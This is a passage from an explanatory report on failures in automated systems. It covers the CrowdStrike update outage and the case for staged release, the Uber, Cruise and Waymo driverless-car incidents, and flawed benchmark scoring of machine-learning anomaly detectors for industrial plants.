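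The next time the sensor examined this kind of activity on a machine with the new file, it looked for a 21st value in a list of 20. It read whatever lay beyond the end of the list, treated it as a memory address, and tried to read from that address. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed. The code lacked a check on the list's length that would have prevented the crash.

Restarting usually did not help. The file was still on the disk and the sensor loaded early in startup, so the machine often crashed again before it could download a corrected file. In most cases somebody had to start the machine in recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

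### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors to come back online.

Airlines were among the most visible victims. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, and the disruption affected 1.3 million of its customers and cost it $500 million, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026). Other large airlines recovered much faster. Delta had trouble with its crew-scheduling system, a problem Fortune compares to one that prolonged an earlier breakdown at Southwest. The CrowdStrike update crashed Delta's computers, but it does not fully explain the airline's slow recovery.

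The outage also interrupted work at some factories and ports, although its effects on industry are much less well documented. At many plants, operators monitor and adjust equipment from Windows computers. The controllers that run the equipment usually have other operating systems, so a crash of this kind would not stop them directly. But the operators would lose their view of a process that was still running, much as FirstEnergy's operators did when their alarms failed in 2003.

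### What staged release does

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group of machines first, waits, and sends it to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. Engineers often call these groups rings. The share of machines exposed to a faulty update is the combined share in the rings that received it before someone noticed the fault and stopped the release.

CrowdStrike has not published the size of its rings, so the numbers here are illustrative. In this example, an update reaches 0.1% of 8.5 million machines immediately, 1% after 30 minutes, 10% after 60 and 100% after 90. The table compares this with a release that reaches all the machines at a steady rate over 78 minutes.

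| Time until someone stops the release | Machines exposed, steady release | Machines exposed, staged release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.1 million (13%) | 8,500 (0.1%) |
| 40 minutes | 4.4 million (51%) | 85,000 (1%) |
| 70 minutes | 7.6 million (90%) | 850,000 (10%) |
| 100 minutes | 8.5 million (100%) | 8.5 million (100%) |

The last row shows that staging does not help if the fault takes longer to notice than the whole release takes. The wait after each stage has to be longer than the time needed to detect a problem. The company also has to monitor the right things, because a crashed machine stops reporting and a company that looks only at error reports might see nothing wrong. A sudden drop in the number of machines online would be a much better signal.

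Staging also works poorly for rare faults. If a fault affects a fraction q of machines, the chance that it appears at least once in a ring of n machines is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A fault that affects one machine in 10,000 has a 57% chance of appearing among the first 8,500 machines, and is almost certain to appear among the first 85,000. But one crash among thousands of machines may look like an ordinary breakdown, so engineers might not stop the release. The machines in the first ring also need to resemble the rest, because a ring made up only of office laptops may not reveal a fault that affects computers at airport check-in desks.

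Releasing the July rule update in stages would have made the fault easy to catch, because the update crashed so many machines so quickly. The sensor code containing the original mismatch had run on customers' machines since February without a crash, and a slower release of that code would not have revealed the defect because no rule had yet triggered it. Staging would not have helped NATS, whose software ran for nearly five years before it received the flight plan that made it fail.

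### The case for haste

Attackers can use a new technique against many organisations within hours, and each machine is unprotected until it receives the update. The risk of delaying an update has to be weighed against the chance that it is faulty.

Suppose one update in 1,000 would crash 8.5 million machines if CrowdStrike released it everywhere at once, an average of 8,500 crashes per update. Releasing updates in stages would prevent nearly all of these crashes, but most machines would receive each update 90 minutes later. If a successful attack did as much harm as a crash, staging would be worthwhile unless the delay let attackers into more than about 8,500 extra machines per update. If an attack did 100 times as much harm, which is possible when criminals steal data or encrypt a whole network, that threshold would fall to about 85.

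It is therefore reasonable to release some updates quickly. A company could keep a faster schedule for attacks that are already spreading, waiting only a few minutes between rings. Even a five-minute wait would probably have limited the July outage to a small fraction of its size, if somebody had been watching.

Haste is a much weaker excuse for skipping a basic test that takes minutes. CrowdStrike relied on the validator and did not run each new set of rules on a working sensor before release. Delta has argued in court that trying the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. The root-cause report makes this plausible, because the crash needed only a common kind of Windows activity.

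### What NATS and CrowdStrike changed

On the night of 18 September 2023, three weeks after the failure, NATS installed a software fix that stops this combination of features from causing the error. The more useful recommendations in NATS' report concern unfamiliar faults. They include guidance on when to call a supplier, a single list of suppliers' emergency contacts, a review of whether one person should oversee each incident, and better documentation for engineers who do not specialise in the system.

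The report doesn't recommend changing how the system responds to a plan that it can't process. If another combination of features caused a critical error, the main computer and its backup might stop again, although engineers would now know to look for a stuck message. NATS also rejects storing more than four hours of data, arguing that the extra data would be out of date by the time anyone needed it. This seems right because plans change so often, and shortening a failure would help more than storing more data.

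CrowdStrike fixed the fault at several points. The sensor now supplies all 21 values and checks the length of the list before reading it. The tools that build the sensor compare the number of fields with the number of values, and automated tests try a specific value in every field. CrowdStrike also tests each new set of rules before release, then sends it to one group of computers at a time, waiting between groups to collect data. Customers can choose when and where to install the rules.

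Customers who choose to wait a day before updating avoid most faulty updates, because other customers will have found the faults, but they go without protection from the newest attacks for that day. If nearly everyone waited, the faults would appear a day later. Critical systems such as airline operations could reasonably wait longer than office laptops.

The sensor still runs partly in the kernel. CrowdStrike says it will move functions out as Windows adds support, but it also says much work remains before a security product could do without a kernel component. Until then, a serious error in the sensor can stop the whole machine.

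### Delta and CrowdStrike in court

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, and CrowdStrike sued Delta the same day. Gizmodo reports that Delta claims about $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, and that it saved $50 million on fuel. Reuters gives a figure of $500 million, probably because it subtracts the fuel savings.

Delta accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence for releasing the update with almost no testing and without a staged rollout, and of installing it without Delta's consent. According to ch-aviation, CrowdStrike replies that its contract allowed it to update Delta's systems. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the slow recovery on Delta's outdated systems and its refusal of help. Both sides may be partly right, since the update caused the crashes and other airlines recovered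 sooner from the same fault.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue much of its case, including gross negligence and computer trespass. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that she dismissed other claims, including product liability, and that the contract may cap any damages. The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was negligent. Under Georgia law, a judge can dismiss a claim at that stage only if it is certain to fail.

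When CrowdStrike filed its accounts for the quarter ending in April 2026, the case was still in discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other. A federal court dismissed airline passengers' suit against CrowdStrike in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. In June 2026 the US Department of Transportation closed its investigation of Delta's response without seeking a penalty. Passengers' suits against Delta were still pending, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

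CrowdStrike's direct costs have been much smaller than its customers' losses. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual accounts, and the later quarterly filing together record about $196 million in incident-related expenses through April 2026, after insurance. Delta alone claims nearly three times as much. A supplier that bears only part of the cost of a faulty update has less reason to delay and test its updates than its customers would like. Delta's suit could change this if the court finds gross negligence and awards substantial damages.

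## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

The flight-plan software at NATS followed rules that engineers could read line by line. Nobody can write rules for recognising every pedestrian, cyclist and traffic cone from raw sensor data, so developers of driverless cars also train machine-learning models on large numbers of examples. In the cases below, these models did much of the detecting, but engineers wrote many of the rules for what the car did next, and those rules account for much of the harm.

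The software in a driverless car repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Perception: cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect objects, and software classifies them as vehicles, pedestrians and so on.
2. Prediction: the software estimates where each object will go.
3. Planning: it chooses a path and speed that avoid them.
4. Control: it steers, accelerates and brakes.

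An error in the first step can pass through the other three even if they work as designed. The car's fallback manoeuvres include pulling over, stopping in its lane and handing control to a person.

### Uber: 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with an Uber employee in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

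Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions and couldn't estimate its speed until it had at least two positions again.

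| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
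| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A person walking beside a bicycle is hard to classify. But if the software had kept the object's earlier positions, it could have worked out under any of these labels that something was moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane. The NTSB also found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators met them regularly and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

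### What the one-second delay cost

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), the most that Uber allowed. In such emergencies the software held back braking for one second, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no warning when the delay began.

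After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to soften it. It sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB's data allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact, and was already slowing slightly for a turn ahead. The estimates below assume that the car had instead braked immediately.

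| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| Within Uber's limits at the time | about 30 mph |
| With the faster build-up of braking that Uber later allowed | about 22 mph |
| At 0.92 g, which police found the car could manage on that road | Stops just short |

The last row comes from the usual formula for stopping distance:

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 19.3² ÷ (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 metres.

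Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so a low-speed impact is more likely than stopping in time. The table also shows that removing the delay would not have been enough. Uber limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, and in the last second this limit mattered almost as much as the delay.

Pedestrians are much more likely to survive being hit at lower speeds. In a 2011 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Brian Tefft estimated the average risk of death at 10% for an impact at 23 mph, 25% at 32 mph and 50% at 42 mph. Even late braking might well have saved her life.

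The repeated reclassification took up about 4.4 seconds, more than the delay did. Uber later simulated the crash with software that kept an object's past positions and allowed for people crossing anywhere. That version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. Because Uber had already studied this crash, the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next one, but it supports the NTSB's account of what went wrong.

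Uber removed the delay in stages after the crash and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

### The backups Uber gave up

Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators. The company had cut the crew from two people to one in the autumn of 2017, and its supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the driver-facing cameras.

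People are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and the NTSB cites decades of research showing that they get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. A design that gives the person watching one second to act, and no alert, has hardly any backup. Boeing similarly assumed that 737 MAX pilots would react in time.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by the British firm Thatcham Research, a standard car of this model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle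 or slowed substantially. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

### Cruise: a frontal impact classed as a side impact

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing Market Street in San Francisco with nobody inside. A human driver in the next lane hit a woman who was crossing the road ahead against the signal, throwing her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

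Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to review the crash and published its technical report (Cruise, 2024). The Cruise car's learned models tracked both the woman and the other car accurately until that car hit her. After that, the models classified her only intermittently. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her because it detected something in the road ahead that it could not identify.

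The rest of the sequence took less than nine seconds:

1. The collision detector registered an impact and looked up where the object had been just beforehand.
2. The lidar sensors responsible could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The detector therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
3. The rules treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one and called for the car to pull over to the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have called for an emergency stop.
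4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map hid this from the software.
5. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again 0.05 seconds later, reaching 7.7 mph.
6. The woman's body held back one of the wheels. The mismatch in wheel speeds looked like a mechanical fault, and the car stopped for that reason.

In Tempe the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian. Classification made no difference in this crash, because the collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. The software got the pedestrian's position wrong, and no rule linked the person the car had been tracking a moment earlier to the object it had just run over.

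The car eventually stopped because of a detector meant for something else. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Koopman drew on the same review but judged the car more harshly. Exponent stressed that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But its own calculations show that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. A computer can react in that time, though a person can't, and developers claim quick reactions as one of the main advantages of driverless cars.

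### When to stop and when to pull over

A fallback manoeuvre is meant to bring a driverless car to what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". As Koopman points out, the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk may be far from minimal.

Cruise had several fallback manoeuvres for faults in the car itself:

| Fault | Fallback |
|---|---|
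| Reduced performance | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually and steer clear of places such as intersections |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

Pulling over demands the most from the car's sensors, because they have to detect what is around the car and underneath it. Stopping in the lane demands little from them, but the car becomes an obstacle. Another vehicle could hit it at full speed on a freeway at night, a train could hit it on a railway crossing, and it can hold up a fire engine in a narrow street. Cruise's cars had already caused trouble of this kind, including a long line of them that stopped in San Francisco's North Beach in August 2023. Koopman suspects that criticism of these incidents encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly, although he offers no direct evidence.

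Moving after a collision makes sense only if

chance that someone is trapped × harm from moving < harm from staying.

On a 25 mph street late in the evening, with traffic already stopped by a crash, the risk of staying stopped is small. The risk of moving is large if the car has just hit something that may be a person. After a minor scrape between two cars on a busy freeway, staying stopped is the greater risk. Cruise's rule was therefore not absurd, but it depended on a classification that was least reliable just after an impact, when the object was too close for the sensors.

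A short wait would have helped, and ten seconds would probably have been enough. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. Koopman recommends that cars wait for remote staff after any collision and locate every nearby pedestrian before moving.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the software and says that a car running the new version would have stayed where it was. Cruise estimated that the old version could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years. A fault too rare for any test driver to encounter can therefore be almost certain to recur across a large fleet.

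California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed that its car had dragged a pedestrian. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise first met with officials. The law firm that investigated for Cruise found no proof that the company intended to deceive officials, but reported that Cruise had played them a video over a poor connection without explaining what it showed. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

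### Waymo: the queue for confirmation

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that it affected 130,000 PG&E customers at one point, and that videos showed driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes the software first requests confirmation from a remote employee. These employees answer questions while the car continues to drive itself. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog built up. Some cars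 waited for answers on streets that were already jammed.

Waymo had introduced the check early in its deployment as a reasonable precaution. A signal that looks dark may be working but hidden by glare or a lorry, and driving through a red light can kill someone. When the fleet was small, a remote check took one person a few seconds.

The problem was the timing of the cars' requests for checks. Waymo has not given figures for its staff or the requests, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 20 employees each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send an average of 10 a minute. If the requests are independent, the chance of more than 40 in any given minute is below one in a trillion, so the team seems to have more than enough staff.

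A power cut makes the requests anything but independent. If they rise to 60 a minute, the backlog grows according to

backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes.

After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A person who answers in 30 seconds is still a good check, but the queue makes that check useless, because a car that waits 15 minutes in an intersection blocks traffic. In practice the backlog would level off, but only because more and more of the fleet would be standing still and sending no new requests.

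Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam requires moving particular cars first, which is difficult for remote staff who deal with each car separately.

Hiring enough staff for the worst day would be expensive, and the extra staff would be idle nearly all the time. It would be cheaper to have one employee confirm that the power is out in a whole district and apply that answer to every car in it. Cars could also pull over, if there was room, before requesting confirmation, so that a slow answer did less harm. Waymo eventually did something like this by hand when it suspended the service, told the cars to park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

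Waymo chose to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark signals "more decisively". This addresses the right part of the problem, because it removes the requests that a power cut triggers from many cars at once. But it also removes a check when streets are crowded and pedestrians have no signals either. Every car would also rely on the same information, so a mistake in it could affect them all.

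### Closed freeways, 2026

The cars in San Francisco stopped because their software detected its own uncertainty. In 2026 Waymo had the opposite problem when its cars drove into closed sections of freeway as if they were open.

California restricted Waymo's freeway driving after incidents in construction zones in May. In June, the company recalled the software in nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

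Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the problem recurred in the autumn, when three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car, on Highway 280, tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling the repeated entries an imminent hazard to the public. Despite the headline, the order applied only to California. Waymo itself extended the pause to its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and kept running on ordinary streets.

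Waymo then filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that vehicles entered closed lanes 11 times. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury related to these entries and that it was still working on a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

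In these cases the cars missed the closures, and a fallback manoeuvre gives little protection against a miss because it starts only when the software detects that something is wrong. A car that has not recognised a closure carries on driving. Construction zones are hard because crews lay out cones and signs differently each time and the car's map may still show an open road. Whatever changes Waymo made after May did not cover enough of that variety. The workers behind the cones depend entirely on the car recognising that the lane is closed.

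The suspension was a kind of fallback, and a well-chosen one, because it stopped the activity in which the fault was dangerous and left the rest of the service running. A company that controls every car can do this in hours, while nobody could keep a particular group of human drivers off the freeway so quickly.

### How safe the cars are

Waymo does have a strong record on ordinary crashes. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

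In the method that Waymo's researchers published in 2025, the calculation is

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's injury crashes per mile ÷ human injury crashes per mile).

Waymo's figure includes every crash in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was to blame. The human figure comes from police records and estimates of traffic in the same areas. The researchers raise it to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police, and adjust it for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

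Chance can no longer explain much of the reduction in Waymo's injury crashes. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, a round number used for illustration, they would have had about 1,080 over this distance and Waymo would have had about 194. Random variation could change Waymo's count by roughly 27 either way, which would change the reduction by less than three percentage points.

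Errors in the human crash rate are a bigger worry, because the adjustment for unreported crashes is an estimate and Waymo made the comparison itself. But the human rate would have to be more than five times too high to account for Waymo's whole advantage. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police records and found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars are very probably less dangerous than the average driver on the streets where they operate.

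The human average in this comparison includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a careful driver in a modern car would be a tougher standard. Waymo can also withdraw its cars when conditions are bad, as it did during the power cut, while many people have to drive anyway. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion, because at the national average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three over the same distance.

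An injury-crash rate also excludes failures that don't injure anyone in a crash, such as a car driving into an empty construction zone or blocking an ambulance.

The rate is more informative about some rare faults than others, depending on whether they affect cars one at a time. Miles are the right measure for a fault like Cruise's, which does. If no such event occurs in n miles, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence). For 270 million miles, that is less than one per 90 million miles, near the safer end of Cruise's estimate for its own fault. Even this limit holds only if the software stayed the same throughout, and Waymo updates it regularly.

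Miles driven are the wrong measure of a fleet's exposure to failures that affect every car at once. If 4,000 cars each drive 100 miles in a day, they cover 400,000 miles, but that is still only one day in which a citywide power cut, a network failure or an earthquake could happen. A fleet ten times as large would drive ten times as many miles without providing any more evidence about earthquakes, and it would send ten times as many requests for help when one happened.

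The benefit remains substantial despite this uncertainty. On the round numbers above, Waymo's cars have already avoided nearly 900 injury crashes, and a fleet-wide failure would have to hurt many people to outweigh that. The December backlog mainly caused congestion. But the record covers past software in mostly normal conditions, and even a staged release could miss a new fault that appears only when traffic signals fail across a city.

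## Machine-learning detectors and AI agents under test

Machine-learning systems in power grids and industrial plants have no record comparable to Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles of driving, partly because most of those in use only advise people. The evidence about them comes mainly from tests on recorded data and from simulations in which an AI system also takes action.

### What is in use

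Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which studies grid technology for the US Department of Energy, rates AI fault detection at 7 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness. According to INL's *SI-Assisted Fault Detection*, updated in February 2026 ("SI" is "super intelligence", its term for AI), many protection-equipment vendors have begun to deploy such systems, but commercial use is still limited. INL expects them to serve mainly as passive observers for the first few years, while conventional protection continues to trip lines independently. Letting a model trip a line by itself would require much more testing and evidence.

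*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), another INL report, describes several systems at American utilities. The table combines these examples with one from INL's page.

| System | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Southern California Edison's AWARE | Looks for irregular electrical waveforms that may precede equipment failure | Advises |
| California grid operator's pilot of OATI Genie | Helps staff to assess reports of equipment outages | Advises |
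| Dairyland Power's VoltWrite | Gives field inspectors a private language model | Advises |
| Entergy Louisiana's smart-meter system | Predicts transformer failures, sends crews and reroutes power | Advises and acts |

Entergy's system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of lost power, or about 90 minutes per outage. These figures are estimates, since nobody can observe a prevented outage. Stewart and colleagues do not say how often the system needlessly switched power or replaced a transformer.

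*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) reports that recovery from faults in process plants still relies heavily on human operators. Learned controllers have handled some routine control, however. The Japanese company Yokogawa announced in 2022 that one had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant's owner formally adopted it the next year. In transport, driverless cars are the main systems that act directly on the output of learned models.

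Language models have a smaller role so far. Sandia National Laboratories uses them to prepare data for a separate model that detects and locates attacks on the grid. Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* reports that this cut the preparation from two months to a few hours and raised accuracy from 85% to 95%. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector of rare events, though, because if one record in 1,000 came from an attack, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate. The project's government sponsor, CESER (2026), warns that data invented by the language model could hide a real attack or produce a false alarm. Sandia's team has not yet solved that problem or tested the system with a utility.

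### How a learned detector works

Engineers usually train a machine-learning detector on recordings of normal operation. It learns to predict each sensor's next reading from the recent readings of all the sensors. In use, it compares its predictions with the actual readings, combines the errors into one score, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

Errors in related sensors tend to move together, and a good score takes this into account. Suppose two meters measure the flow in the same pipe. Let a and b be their prediction errors, each measured in standard deviations from its usual value, and let c be the correlation between them. A common score is

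score = (a² + b² − 2 × c × a × b) ÷ (2 × (1 − c²)).

In normal operation this score averages 1. If c is 0.9 and both errors are one standard deviation high, the score is about 0.5. If one is high and the other low by the same amount, the score is 10. Fixed limits on each meter would miss this disagreement, because neither reading would look strange by itself. But a fault that pushes both meters the same way gets a low score, because it fits the learned pattern.

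Designers often set the alarm threshold so that 99% of normal scores fall below it, as *PhaseNet++* (2026) does for a newer detector. One normal reading in 100 then causes a false alarm, as long as the plant keeps behaving as it did in the recordings.

Many researchers test their detectors on data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), the original release covers 51 sensors and actuators over 11 days. The plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers attacked it 41 times over the other four. Labels mark which readings were recorded during an attack, so researchers can count a detector's hits and false alarms.

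Two other common datasets are WADI, from a water-distribution test bed, and HAI, which combines a boiler, a turbine and water-treatment equipment with simulated power generation. Attacks are far more common in all three than in any working plant. They make up about 12% of the SWaT test readings, 6% of WADI's and 4% of HAI's, according to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026).

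### When random guesses scored well

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack) with recall (the share of attack readings that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

For years, many researchers adjusted detectors' results before scoring them. If a detector flagged even one reading during an attack, they counted every reading in that attack as detected. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends this "point adjustment" on the grounds that operators need to know whether a detector caught the event, and the number of readings it flagged hardly matters. That is a fair description of what operators want, but the method gives credit for whole events while counting false alarms one reading at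 a time, which favours detectors that raise alarms at random.

For example, a detector might flag 1% of all readings at random. If every attack lasts 300 readings, the chance of flagging at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

After adjustment, recall is about 95%. If attacks make up 12% of the readings, precision is about 93% and F1 is 0.94. Without the adjustment, recall is 1%, precision is 12%, and F1 is 0.02.

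Real datasets gave similar results. In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), Garg, Zhang and colleagues obtained adjusted F1 scores of 0.85, 0.74 and 0.76 from a random detector on three datasets from spacecraft and computer servers. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) reports that Kim and colleagues argued the same year that random scores could beat several recently published detectors under this method.

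Researchers have since proposed better measures. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them on six datasets, not including SWaT. With one try, the random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the data series. But luck could still raise scores on some measures. With the best of three random tries, one measure gave the random detector a competitive score on a quarter of the series. A published score therefore means little unless the researchers also report how many versions they tried.

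### What corrected tests find

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared five published detectors without point adjustment. The table shows how well each one ranked attacks above normal operation, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
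|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| TranAD | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| NSIBF | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GeCo | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The best detector is different on each dataset. TranAD performs best on HAI but worse than guessing on SWaT. A detector's good result on one plant is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

The thresholds failed more badly. Shi and colleagues set each one to flag 1% of the normal training readings. On the SWaT test data, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of normal readings. The fifth, GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. The plant's normal behaviour had moved away from the training data, though the researchers did not identify the physical cause. Three of those four detectors still ranked attacks well above normal readings, so an engineer who looked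 only at the ranking would not have expected so many false alarms.

Retraining on recent data can fail as a remedy because the data may contain the problem that the detector is supposed to find. One SWaT attack lasted about ten hours, and when Shi and colleagues regularly updated what counted as normal, some detectors began treating the attack as normal. GeCo's ranking score on SWaT fell from 0.89 to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

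Updating only the detectors whose scores had been high for most of the recording raised the average ranking across all 15 combinations from 0.75 to 0.81, while updating all of them raised it to 0.76. But the researchers chose which detectors to update after seeing the whole recording, and on a set of short chemical batches, only 5 of the 17 updates recommended by the same rule helped.

### From a false-alarm rate to alarms per day

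One of the HAI tests can be used to estimate the workload in a control room. Shi and colleagues applied two scoring methods to the same GDN predictions and set both thresholds to give a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. HAI contains one reading per second, and the detector makes one decision for every ten readings, or 8,640 a day.

| Scoring method | Attack readings detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms per day |
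|---|---|---|---|
| GDN's own style of scoring | 38.4% | 0.51% | about 44 |
| Score that allows for correlated errors | 72.1% | 2.19% | about 189 |

The second method found nearly twice as many attack readings but gave more than four times as many false alarms. A display could merge consecutive alarms, so an operator might see fewer. Even so, Enbridge's leak-detection analysts came to expect a harmless explanation when they received at most about eight calls a day. Under industry guidance on alarm management, about 150 alarms a day is a reasonable load for one operator, counting every alarm in the plant.

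Most of these alarms would be false even in the test data, where about 2% of the readings belong to attacks. At the second method's rates, the detector correctly flags about 670 readings and wrongly flags about 860. In a plant with one real event a year, nearly every alarm would be false, as on a power line that rarely has a fault. Such a detector could still help engineers decide what to inspect, but connecting it to an automatic shutdown would stop the plant many times a day.

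### Controllers on a simulated grid

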